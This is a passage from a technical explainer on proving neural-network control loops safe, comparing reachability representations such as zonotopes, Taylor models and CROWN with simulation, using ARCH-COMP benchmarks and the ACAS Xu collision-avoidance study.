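The upper end adds x = 1 to u = 0.5, although the network outputs 0.5 only when x = −1. Interval arithmetic drops the dependence of the command on the state, so the calculation includes cases where the controller pushes the plant the wrong way. The worst-case bound on the Lipschitz constant had the same flaw. Each further step multiplies the width by 1.5, so after ten steps the computed interval is about ±57.7, even though the actual loop has almost come to rest.

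### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of linear dependence. It writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1:

x = c + g1 · ε1 + … + gp · εp

Two quantities that contain the same symbol vary together. Adding quantities and multiplying them by the network's weights is exact in this form, and only the ReLU needs an approximation. If a neuron's input y ranges from l to h, with l negative and h positive, the tool replaces the ReLU by a sloping strip:

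relu(y) = λ · y + μ + μ · ε, with λ = h/(h − l) and μ = −l · h/(2(h − l))

The new symbol ε stands for the approximation error. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no strip, because its output is simply y or 0. In the example both inputs range from −1 to 1, so λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.25:

relu(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25 · ε2

relu(−x) = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25 · ε3

u = −0.5x − 0.125 · ε2 + 0.125 · ε3

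By itself, this command ranges over ±0.75, which is wider than the interval result of ±0.5. But the term −0.5x still refers to the state, so

x + u = 0.5x − 0.125 · ε2 + 0.125 · ε3

which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. A looser bound on the network has given a tighter bound on the loop. This is one reason why a tool that does well on networks alone may do badly on closed loops. The set now shrinks by a quarter at each step, to about ±0.056 after ten.

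Every strip adds a symbol, so the cruise controller's 100 neurons could add 5,000 symbols over 50 periods. Tools therefore merge small terms into a few larger ones, which loses information about how quantities depend on each other. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) limits the number of independent symbols in this way to keep the amount of computation per step fixed. A zonotope is also always convex and symmetric about its centre, so it can only enclose a curved set loosely.

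### Polynomial zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the symbols. For example, a polynomial zonotope can exactly represent the curve formed by the points (ε, ε²). The smallest ordinary zonotope containing this curve is a two-dimensional region, so it also includes points that are not on the curve.

Kochdumper and colleagues use this to replace each ReLU by a parabola. On [−1, 1], one of their formulas gives 0.25 · (y + 1)², which is level with the ReLU at both ends and up to 0.25 above it in between. After centring the error, the first neuron becomes

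relu(x) = 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.125 + 0.125 · ε2

with half the error of the zonotope's strip. The second neuron has the same formula with −0.5x in place of 0.5x. When the network subtracts one from the other, the squares cancel, because both refer to the same x. The command is then −0.5x with an error of at most 0.125, and the state after one step lies in [−0.625, 0.625].

For sigmoid and tanh neurons, whose outputs follow smooth S-shaped curves, Kochdumper and colleagues usually got better results by fitting the parabola to ten sample points than by calculating it from a formula. A poor fit cannot make the method unsound, because the tool separately bounds the largest difference between the parabola and the neuron's output and adds that bound to the set.

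Squaring makes the representation grow quickly. By Kochdumper and colleagues' formula, a polynomial with ten terms can have 65 after one layer and 2,210 after two, unless the tool merges some terms. For the ACAS Xu networks, they used parabolas only in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and a remainder, an interval that covers everything the polynomial misses. It suits the plant, whose motion over a short time is close to a polynomial in time and in the starting state. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, give the example

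x(t) = a + (2a − 0.5a²) · t, with a between −1 and 1 and t between 0 and 1

A single expression of this kind describes the trajectories from all starting values a. Setting t = 1 gives the set at the next sample, and letting t vary gives the tube.

The polynomial part of a Taylor model can represent curved dependence, but the remainder is tracked only as a range. Suppose the example's state x after one step is 0.5a plus a remainder of ±0.25, and the next command, which is added to the state, is exactly −0.5x. The polynomial part halves to 0.25a. The remainder should halve too, but the tool treats the state's error of ±0.25 and the command's error of ±0.125 as unrelated, so it adds them to get ±0.375. If it had given the error a symbol, as a zonotope does, the result would have been ±0.125. Kochdumper and colleagues say this growth of the remainder is why two tools that pass Taylor models through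 the network were slower.

A Taylor expansion also needs derivatives, so it cannot cross the kink in a ReLU. Schilling and colleagues therefore use Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, and convert between them in every period. In one of their examples, a state variable is

0.6a² − 0.5a + 0.4b + 1.7

where a and b are symbols between −1 and 1. A zonotope has no place for the square, so the conversion replaces 0.6a² by its range, 0 to 0.6:

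2.0 − 0.5a + 0.4b ± 0.3

The linear part is unchanged, but the curved part no longer depends on a. To limit this loss, Schilling and colleagues keep the original Taylor model for the state and update only the commands, so the state variables stay linked to each other from one period to the next.

Even for smooth functions, a Taylor polynomial can be a bad choice if the set is wide. It matches the function at a single point, and a higher degree improves the match only within a limited distance of that point. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, compare it with a Chebyshev polynomial, which fits the function across the whole interval. The table shows the largest error for the sigmoid function on [−4, 4], where the function itself stays between 0 and 1:

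| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.00000000006 |

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is smooth for all real x, but its denominator is zero at the imaginary numbers ±πi. Its Taylor series around 0 therefore converges only within a distance of π, about 3.14, while the interval extends to 4. If a controller switches between two modes using the steeper function 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), the limit falls to π · τ. With τ = 0.25, high-degree Taylor polynomials centred on the switching point can't give good bounds beyond about ±0.79. The limit is smallest for a series centred there, where the controller changes its behaviour.

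The gain in a closed loop is much smaller than the table suggests, because the other losses in the computation remain. With polynomials of degree 4, Xie and Alanwar could start from sets between 1.02 and 1.67 times as wide. When the plant's equations are themselves polynomials, the two methods give identical results. However, on two safe loops without neural networks, the Taylor version lost its enclosure after 17 and 21 of 100 steps, while the Chebyshev version proved both loops safe.

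### Linear bound propagation

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which encloses a whole network between two linear functions of its input. It first puts each neuron between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l to h across zero, these are

s · y ≤ relu(y) ≤ h · (y − l)/(h − l)

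where s can be any slope from 0 to 1. CROWN sets s to 1 if h is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

It then works backwards from the output, layer by layer. For an upper bound on the output, it replaces a neuron by its upper line if the neuron has a positive weight and by its lower line if the weight is negative. In the example, s is 1 for both neurons, so

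u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25 · (1 − x) = −0.75x + 0.25

u ≥ −0.25 · (x + 1) − 0.5x = −0.75x − 0.25

Adding x to both sides shows that the next state lies between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25. For x in [−1, 1], these bounds give [−0.5, 0.5], which is exactly the true set of next states.

CROWN's perfect result was partly luck. The answer would have been ±0.75 with s = 0.5, as with the zonotope, and ±1 with s = 0. The best slope depends on how the command affects the plant, but the rule about areas doesn't depend on the plant. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. The tool must also keep the bounds as functions of x when it computes the plant's next state. If it reduced them to numbers first, the command would range over [−1, 1] and the next state over [−2, 2], a looser bound than plain intervals give.

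The next table repeats the calculation for ten steps, starting each step from the interval the previous one produced. It omits Taylor models because of the kink.

| Method | Keeps | Loses | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | range of each quantity | all dependence | ±1.5 | ±57.7 |
| Zonotope | linear dependence | curvature | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
| Polynomial zonotope | linear and curved dependence | detail in merged terms | ±0.625 | ±0.0091 |
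| CROWN with s = 1 | two linear bounds in x | curvature | ±0.5 | ±0.00098 |
| True set | | | ±0.5 | ±0.00098 |

### The wrapping effect

With several state variables, a tool can lose precision even if there is no network and the plant is linear. For example, a plant with two state variables might rotate its state by 45 degrees at each step, starting from a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it extends to ±1.41. If the tool keeps only this box, the next step rotates the whole box, and the upright box around the result is larger still. After eight steps, the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide as the starting square.

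The wrapping effect occurs because the tool encloses each result in a shape it can store, and the next step treats the whole shape as reachable, including the parts that the result doesn't fill. A zonotope avoids this when the set rotates, because it can rotate with the set. The effect returns when the tool merges symbols or converts from one representation to another. Schilling and colleagues observe that the simplest way to analyse a loop, connecting an existing tool for networks to an existing tool for differential equations, converts the set in every control period and often produces sets too large to be useful.

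Feedback that shrinks the state quickly can offset the approximation error. In the zonotope calculation, the loop halves the width of the old set and the error from the ReLUs adds back a quarter of that width, so the enclosure still shrinks. If the loop reduced the state by only 10 per cent per step, the same error would make the enclosure grow by 15 per cent per step. After ten steps, the enclosure would be four times its original width, while the true set would have shrunk to about a third of its own.

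### Splitting the starting set

A tool can also cut the starting set into pieces and analyse each one separately. If the example starts from [0, 1], the first neuron always outputs x and the second always outputs 0, so neither needs a strip, and the zonotope calculation gives exactly [0, 0.5]. The other half, [−1, 0], gives [−0.5, 0]. The two results together make up the true set.

The result depends on where the cut is made. A cut at 0.5 leaves the piece [−1, 0.5], in which both neurons can still switch on and off, and the combined result is [−0.67, 0.5]. With more state variables, the best place to cut is harder to see. *Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* also uses the symbols to help choose it, since they keep information about each starting variable through the loop.

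Splitting also tightens interval bounds, though more slowly. The same cut at zero gives [−1, 1] after one step. With n equal pieces, the result is ±(0.5 + 1/n), because interval arithmetic still ignores the dependence within each piece. The resulting error grows with each step, so keeping the bounds within ±0.1 after ten steps would take about 580 pieces.

Splitting the starting range into pieces takes little computation with one state variable. With four uncertain starting values, 580 pieces for each would make 113 billion problems. Even halving the range of each of the airplane model's twelve state variables gives 4,096. A tool therefore has to split only selected variables. For a unicycle model with four state variables, Schilling and colleagues split the range of one position into three pieces and the range of the heading into eight, and left the other two whole. The 24 problems took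 93 seconds, and a computer could have run them in parallel. The resulting sets soon overlapped because the controller steered all the pieces to nearly the same states.

Splitting the starting ranges into smaller pieces doesn't always make an analysis succeed. Schilling and colleagues cut each starting range into 30,000 pieces for a double pendulum with a slightly modified controller, but an older tool, Sherlock, still failed after seven control periods.

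A tool can split the problem into cases by whether each ReLU is on or off, instead of by starting state. In each case the network is a linear function, so the calculation is exact. A network with v neurons has up to 2^v cases, or about 10^30 for the cruise controller, though many of them never occur. In the two-neuron example, only two of the four occur, except at the boundary x = 0.

### What "verified" and "unknown" mean

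The method can be proved sound by induction. Let R(k) be the true reachable set after k steps and E(k) the tool's enclosure. At the start they are equal. Suppose that E(k) contains R(k). The tool computes E(k+1) to contain every state the loop can reach in one step from E(k), which includes every state it can reach in one step from R(k). So E(k+1) contains R(k+1), and the same argument applies to every later step. The proof holds even if the enclosures are as crude as the interval result above.

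An enclosure can even prove safety for all time. The zonotope calculation shows that every state in [−1, 1] moves to a state in [−0.75, 0.75], which lies inside the original set. A state that starts in [−1, 1] is therefore still there at every later sampling instant. Between samples it moves in a straight line from one such state to the next, so it stays in [−1, 1] then too. Intervals do not prove this, because they give [−1.5, 1.5], which extends beyond the original set.

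An overlap with the unsafe region proves nothing either way. Suppose that the state must stay below some limit after one step:

| Limit | Zonotope result, up to 0.75 | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | verified | safe |
| 0.6 | unknown | safe, since the highest state is 0.5 |
| 0.4 | unknown | unsafe, since x = 1 leads to 0.5 |

The zonotope gives the same answer in the second and third rows. Splitting at zero would prove the second case safe, and a single simulation from x = 1 would show that the third is unsafe. Several of the competition's tools therefore combine reachability analysis with simulation. CROWN-Reach, for example, includes a falsifier that samples runs.

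A "verified" loop has been proved safe only for a particular model, which includes the plant's equations, the network's weights, the starting set, the range of any disturbances, the timing and the time horizon. If the equations leave out wind, the proof doesn't cover its effects. Two tools can also prove different things about what looks like the same loop. Xie and Alanwar's certificates apply to a formula that advances the plant by one small time step, as a simulator does, rather than to the differential equation it approximates. They explain that a tool could also cover the equation by adding a bound on the formula's error in each step and another bound for the times between steps.

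The tool is a program and can contain bugs, so Xie and Alanwar compared each enclosure with 200,000 random simulations and with runs from all the corners of the starting set. A single state outside the enclosure would have exposed a mistake, but they found no such state. Simulations cannot prove that the enclosures are correct, but they are a useful test of the software that computes them.

### What no tool can do

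No algorithm can decide for every loop whether it is safe. In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) studied hybrid automata, models that combine continuous motion with switches between modes, like a heater that turns on and off. For some restricted classes, an algorithm can always determine whether the model can reach a given state. But they proved that slight extensions make the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. If a model's clocks all run at the same speed, adding one stopwatch that can pause is enough to make the problem undecidable.

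Mitra's *Reachability analysis* bases the proof on the halting problem for two-counter machines. Such a machine is a simple program that can raise, lower and test two numbers, but it can compute anything an ordinary computer can. A hybrid automaton can imitate it and enter a "bad" state exactly when the program stops. A method that could always determine whether the bad state is reachable could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no method can do.

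Schilling and colleagues note that reachability is undecidable for nonlinear plants, and therefore also for loops with neural controllers. So a tool that always finishes and never gives a wrong verdict must sometimes answer "unknown". Undecidability doesn't rule out a proof for any particular loop, and the cruise control benchmark takes seconds to verify.

Verifying a neural network is hard even without a plant. Sasaki and colleagues note that it is NP-complete. For ReLU networks, the problem is to decide whether some input in a given set produces a forbidden output. Checking a proposed input is easy because it takes one run of the network, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as scheduling and many logic puzzles. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power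 of the problem's size. However, NP-completeness does not show that the hardest networks need exponential time. A simple enumeration would have to try all 2^v combinations of active and inactive neurons, but a cleverer method may not need to.

Both limits apply to exact answers. An over-approximation can be quick to compute because it doesn't have to be tight. CROWN's running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons per layer, so doubling the width of every layer makes it take about eight times as long. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, while Reluplex, an exact solver, could take hours on a network with 300.

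### How the competition's tools differ

Sasaki and colleagues describe the four tools that took part in 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a fifth, NNV, which last took part in 2025.

| Tool | Set of commands | Motion of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | CROWN and α-CROWN | Taylor models |
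| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models |
| immrax | CROWN | intervals or polytopes |
| NNV | star sets | CORA's methods |

CORA uses the same representation for the neural network and the system it controls, so the symbols that describe the state also appear in the command. If the first result is too loose, CORA can automatically refine its approximation of individual neurons.

CROWN-Reach inserts CROWN's linear bounds into the Taylor models as formulas, which preserves the dependence missing from the example's ±2 result. It relies heavily on splitting, and graphics processors can compute the bounds for many pieces at once while ordinary processor cores handle the plant.

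JuliaReach follows the method of Schilling and colleagues, with a conversion in each period. The conversion loses some precision but requires little of either the network analysis or the plant analysis, so the developers could improve or replace one without changing the other.

immrax turns the loop into a larger system whose state describes a set. In the simplest version, each original variable becomes two, its lowest and its highest possible value, and one simulation of the larger system gives an enclosure for all trajectories of the original. A second version tracks polytopes, shapes with flat faces, and uses CROWN with equal slopes for the upper and lower lines, the choice that gave ±0.75 in the example. Because immrax can differentiate the whole computation, engineers can also use it during training, to adjust a network's weights until the enclosure becomes smaller. As mentioned earlier,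 it treats the controller as reacting continuously.

NNV represents the network's inputs and outputs by star sets, which are like zonotopes but can also put linear constraints on the symbols. A star set can enclose a ReLU in a triangle, which is tighter than the zonotope's strip, or be split at each neuron to compute the network's output exactly. For a nonlinear plant, NNV passes the output set to CORA, and Schilling and colleagues point out that this step loses the command's dependence on the state. In the running example, a star set keeps enough information to give the exact answer, ±0.5. If the plant analysis received only the range of the command, the answer would again be ±1.5.

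## How do simulation and reachability compare on the same systems?

The falsification and neural-network categories of ARCH-COMP use different benchmarks, so their results do not show how falsification and reachability analysis compare on the same system. But the tools in the neural-network category both simulate some runs and compute reachable sets, and their results show which method settled each case. Bak and Tran also used both methods on the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, running millions of random simulations alongside their formal analysis.

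### Twelve benchmarks on one server

In 2026 all four tools ran on the same 64-core server. Sasaki and colleagues report on 12 benchmarks, which make 23 problems because some have several controllers or starting conditions. Excluding immrax, which analyses a continuous version of each loop, the tools proved 14 of these safe and found counterexamples for seven. Each counterexample took less than 7 seconds to find, and the proofs took between a millisecond and almost an hour. The table gives times in seconds for some of the problems, with a dash where there is no result.

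| Problem | Outcome | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | unsafe | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | unsafe | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | safe | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | safe | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | safe | 412 | 135 | unknown |
| Navigation, robust training | safe | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
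| Spacecraft docking | open | unknown | – | unknown |

The verdicts hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but some proofs became faster. JuliaReach's proof for the "less robust" double pendulum took 40 minutes in 2025 and 14 in 2026, after its developers reworked the libraries that handle Taylor models.

### Counterexamples at the corners

The airplane's counterexample starts with all six of the velocities and angles that can vary at their highest value, 1, a corner that a tester might well try first. By the benchmark's equations, the airplane then drifts sideways at about 1.27 units per second. It has to stay within 1 unit of its original line for 2 seconds, but at that speed it would leave the permitted region after 0.8 seconds, and in the simulation it left even sooner.

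The double pendulum with the "more robust" controller also fails when it starts from the highest corner of its initial set, where both angles and both angular velocities are 1.3. One of these four quantities exceeds the limit of 1.5 within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds. The controller's name is misleading here because the "less robust" controller faces a different requirement, which allows the same quantities to rise to 2.

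Testing every corner takes few simulations when few values vary. The double pendulum's starting set has 16 corners and the airplane's has 64, but a set of input signals described by 40 numbers has about a trillion.

Five of the seven counterexamples came from VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder aircraft and is descending towards it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for 10 seconds. A pilot who follows an advisory can still choose between several accelerations. The tools simplified this by modelling a pilot who always picks the middle one, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

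| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

Here the two methods complement each other, since simulations found the failures and reachability analysis established the safe cases. But the proofs do not cover everything a pilot might do, because picking the worst acceleration at each step may not produce the worst flight overall. A different choice could lead to different advisories later.

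### What an hour of proof buys

The quadrotor has twelve state variables. It starts with three positions and three velocities, each anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. CROWN-Reach split each position range into eight pieces and one velocity range into two, then solved the resulting 1,024 smaller problems in parallel in 3,466 seconds.

In the same time, a tester running one simulation per second could complete 3,466 runs. If those runs started from random states and none failed, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 0.09 per cent on the probability of failure. CROWN-Reach's proof rules out failure from every permitted starting state.

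The time a proof takes and the starting set it covers depend heavily on the tool. CORA proved the quadrotor safe in 33 seconds, about a hundredth of the time CROWN-Reach took. JuliaReach succeeded only with every starting range narrowed by a factor of 100, which over six variables leaves one trillionth of the original starting set.

The training method also affects how much computation a safety proof takes. In the navigation benchmark, a robot must drive around an obstacle and be in its goal region after 6 seconds. The benchmark has two safe controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The developers trained the first by ordinary reinforcement learning on single states. They trained the second on small sets of states and adjusted its weights according to its behaviour over each whole set. CORA took 412 seconds and repeated splitting to prove the first controller safe, but only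 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. Simulations would not reveal this difference, because they would show no violation for either controller. An engineer who plans to prove a loop safe can therefore greatly reduce the computation by choosing a training method that makes the proof easier.

### Where simulations look safe but no proof exists

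In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft starts between 70 and 106 metres from another craft along each of two axes, with a speed of up to 0.28 metres per second along each. For 40 seconds, its total speed must not exceed

0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this speed limit, the competition's only nonlinear safety requirement. The starting set also leaves very little room for over-approximation. At the nearest corner, a craft with the highest permitted starting speeds moves at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. If it headed inwards without firing its thrusters, it would break the limit after about 11 seconds. JuliaReach did prove the requirement for starting speeds half as high, which makes the margin at that corner about 28 times as large.

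Simulations suggest that the full benchmark is safe too, but the tools' answer of "unknown" neither supports nor contradicts this.

The cart-pole benchmark, in which a cart balances a pole, is the other open problem. Its controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, and the requirement applies from second 8 to second 10. A tool must therefore compute the reachable set over 500 control periods, ten times as many as in the cruise control benchmark. CORA found a proof only after shrinking each starting range to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the starting set's volume.

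All these networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which most verification tools cannot yet analyse. A simulator can run such a controller without analysing its structure.

### ACAS Xu: the system and the assumptions

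ACAS Xu has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons, and together they take up about a thousandth of the space of the original rule table. Once a second, the system picks the matching network and gives it five numbers: the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is either "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

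Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, pilots who follow advisories instantly, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions favour the system, so any collision is caused by the advisories. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would be less useful, since real flights involve sensor noise, slow pilots and manoeuvring intruders.

An encounter starts when the intruder comes within 60,760 feet. It ends in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when they have no vertical separation. The ownship can fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. A forward analysis takes a lot of computation because it has to follow encounters from every direction, heading and speed. The collision zone covers about 1/15,000 of the area in which the system operates, so Bak and Tran started there and worked backwards.

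### Searching backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran also changed the system slightly to make the networks easy to analyse. Before the state reaches a network, their version rounds it to the centre of a grid cell, a step they call quantisation. A single run of the network then gives the advisory for every state in the cell, so the analysis doesn't need to examine any neurons and works for networks of any size or design.

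The search proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the collision states into pieces according to the aircraft's positions and speeds, the ownship's heading, the last advisory and whether the aircraft are closing vertically.
2. Rewind a piece by one second. At a fixed turn rate this is a linear calculation, so it gives exactly the states from which the aircraft could have come.
3. Run the networks on every grid cell that these earlier states touch, once for each possible previous advisory. Keep only the cells where the output matches the advisory assumed in the rewinding.
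4. If a kept cell lies beyond 60,760 feet, an encounter can start there, so the quantised system is unsafe. Otherwise, rewind the states in the kept cells by another second.
5. If no cells remain, no encounter can end in this piece.

Suppose a piece ends with a strong left turn. If the network would have advised a weak right turn in one of the earlier cells, no encounter could have reached this collision through that cell, so the search drops the cell. The two aircraft can approach each other at no more than 2,400 feet per second, so a path back to the edge of the system's range takes at least 25 rewinds.

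A collision in the quantised system may not occur in the original, where the networks receive the exact state. Bak and Tran therefore pick a starting state from the unsafe path and simulate the original system from there. If that run is safe, they halve one of the grid's spacings and search again. They proved that this process eventually either proves some quantised version safe or finds a collision in the original system, although in the worst case the grid might have to become as fine as the computer's number format.

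### The collisions and the safe range

Even the coarsest grid exposed failures. Its cells were 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees wide, which divided the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces. The unsafe paths also led to collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them in the original system.

The collisions have different causes. In one, the ownship receives a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes within range but is too slow to avoid it. A longer range might prevent this. In another, described earlier, the system turns the ownship back into the intruder's path. In a third, which takes 159 seconds, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but the network's input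 jumps.

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They then proved the quantised system safe, using a grid twice as fine in position and speed. The proof covered 3.7 million pieces and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The lower speed limit cannot be reduced much, because a collision occurs in the original system when the ownship flies at 964 feet per second.

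The proof applies only to the version of the controller that rounds its inputs. To rely on the proof, a manufacturer would have to build the rounding step into the aircraft's software, which would make the advisories slightly less precise. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could appeal to certification authorities, because a controller with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tests networks for simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical systems on every entry of the original rule table. In the best designs, the networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries, and a small lookup table stored the correct advisory for the rest. The combined system therefore always agrees with the rule table at the grid points. This removes the errors that compression introduced, but any flaw in the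 original rules would remain.

### What random simulation found instead

The 300 million random simulations mentioned earlier, half at the same altitude and half with the aircraft closing vertically, did find collisions, but the collisions covered a much narrower range of conditions. The table compares the fastest ownship involved in a collision, in feet per second:

| Type of encounter | Random simulation | Backward search |
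|---|---|---|
| Same altitude | 452 | 882 |
| Closing vertically | 343 | 964 |

In the same-altitude collisions that random simulation found, the ownship flew at 133 feet per second on average. Collisions also occur at 882 and 964 feet per second, but an engineer who relied on these runs might conclude that the system was safe above 500 feet per second.

The developers originally judged the system by simulating 1.5 million encounters and comparing the number of near collisions with and without it. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. The measure shows whether the system reduces overall risk, while the backward search shows whether it ever fails under the stated assumptions.

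### Sampling first, then proving

Reachability analysis cannot prove an unsafe loop safe, so any time spent attempting that proof is wasted. CORA therefore starts most benchmarks with random simulations and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the requirement. On VerticalCAS, the simulation check took a fraction of a second.

If a simulation violates the requirement, the tool still has to rule out numerical error. CORA and JuliaReach do this by recomputing the run with reachability analysis, which is called validated simulation. They start from one state instead of a large set and compute an enclosure that accounts for rounding and finite time steps. They confirm the violation only if the whole enclosure lies in the unsafe region at some moment.

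Suppose a simulated run misses its safety margin by 0.0003. If the enclosure extends 0.0001 to either side, even its safest point misses the margin by 0.0002, so the violation is real. If the enclosure extends 0.0005 to either side, it includes safe values and the tool cannot confirm the violation. Enclosures around a single run usually stay narrow. The one-neuron example magnifies differences 117-fold over 50 periods, and even then a rounding error of 10^−16 remains negligible.

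This check matters most for tiny violations, such as the 0.00000077 violation that Yaghoubi and Fainekos found by gradient descent. A second run in an ordinary simulator could repeat the same numerical error.

### Guessing a barrier and checking it

The competition's proofs stop at a time limit, such as 5 seconds for cruise control. A barrier certificate can prove safety for all time without computing reachable sets. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

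B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state

∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

Here f(x) is the rate of change of the state in the closed loop. The third condition means that B is decreasing wherever it equals zero, so a trajectory that starts with B at or below zero can never cross into the region where B is positive. That region contains all the unsafe states.

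For example, if the two-neuron network from the previous section reacted continuously, the state would follow x' = −0.5x. Suppose the state starts between −1 and 1, and is unsafe above 3 or below −3. The function B(x) = x² − 4 is at most −3 at the start and at least 5 in the unsafe region. It equals zero at x = 2 and x = −2, where its rate of change is 2x · (−0.5x) = −4. Because B is decreasing at both points, the state can never cross them to reach the unsafe region, so the loop is safe forever.

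For realistic loops, the hard part is finding B. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, used simulations to guess it:

1. Simulate the loop from random starting states.
2. Choose a general form for a function W, such as a quadratic with unknown coefficients. Use linear programming to find coefficients that make W positive and decreasing along all the simulated runs.
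3. Ask the solver dReal whether W fails to decrease at any state in the region between the starting set and the unsafe set. If dReal finds such a state, simulate from there, add the results to the data and return to step 2.
4. Look for a level c such that the region where W is at most c contains every starting state and no unsafe one. Check both conditions with dReal. If they hold, B(x) = W(x) − c is a barrier certificate.

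The simulations are used only to find a candidate, so errors in them cannot make the proof wrong. The guarantee comes from dReal, which checks the candidate over the whole region, including the states between the simulated points.

Tuncali and colleagues tested the method on a car that follows a straight path. The car could start up to 1 unit from the path and had to stay within 5. They tried networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons and needed one to three candidates on average. The procedure took 55 seconds with 10 neurons, 746 with 300 and 153 with 1,000, so the solver's task did not always get harder as the network grew.

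The model had only two state variables, and its controller reacted continuously rather than at intervals. If the method finds no certificate, the system may still be safe, because a quadratic function may be too simple to prove it. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, certificates mostly prove that a system stays in a region or settles at a target, so they suit a limited range of requirements.

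A proof for unlimited time can also start from existing control theory. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted commands in each state and comes with a proof that they keep the plant safe forever. For cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking but permits acceleration only under certain conditions on the gap and speed. A tool then checks whether the network always picks a permitted command. This check is open-loop, but it is enough to prove the closed loop safe because the envelope's proof already covers the plant's behavior. For the VerticalCAS networks, Teuber and colleagues proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and mapped all the regions with counterexamples in others. The method requires a suitable envelope that has already been proved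 safe.

### Using reachability to narrow a search

Reachability analysis can also show which parts of the search space a search can skip. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies this idea to controllers written as ordinary code, with a neural network as the model of the plant. The paper's engine controller takes one of four branches at each step, so ten steps allow 4^10 sequences, or about a million.

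RampoNN groups these sequences into a tree and computes bounds on the robustness value for each group. If the lower bound is positive, every run in the group is safe and RampoNN discards the group. If the upper bound is negative, every run violates the requirement. Otherwise, RampoNN divides the group further. It passes any sequences that remain undecided to the toolbox S-TaLiRo, which searches them for a counterexample.

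This saves time only if the bounds are tight. Tsujio and colleagues used networks whose neurons compute polynomials in a form that is easy to bound. For the engine, RampoNN was the only tool tested that found failures deep in the ten-step tree. With ReLU networks instead, the bounds were so loose that almost every group remained undecided, and the search reached its three-hour limit without finding a failure.

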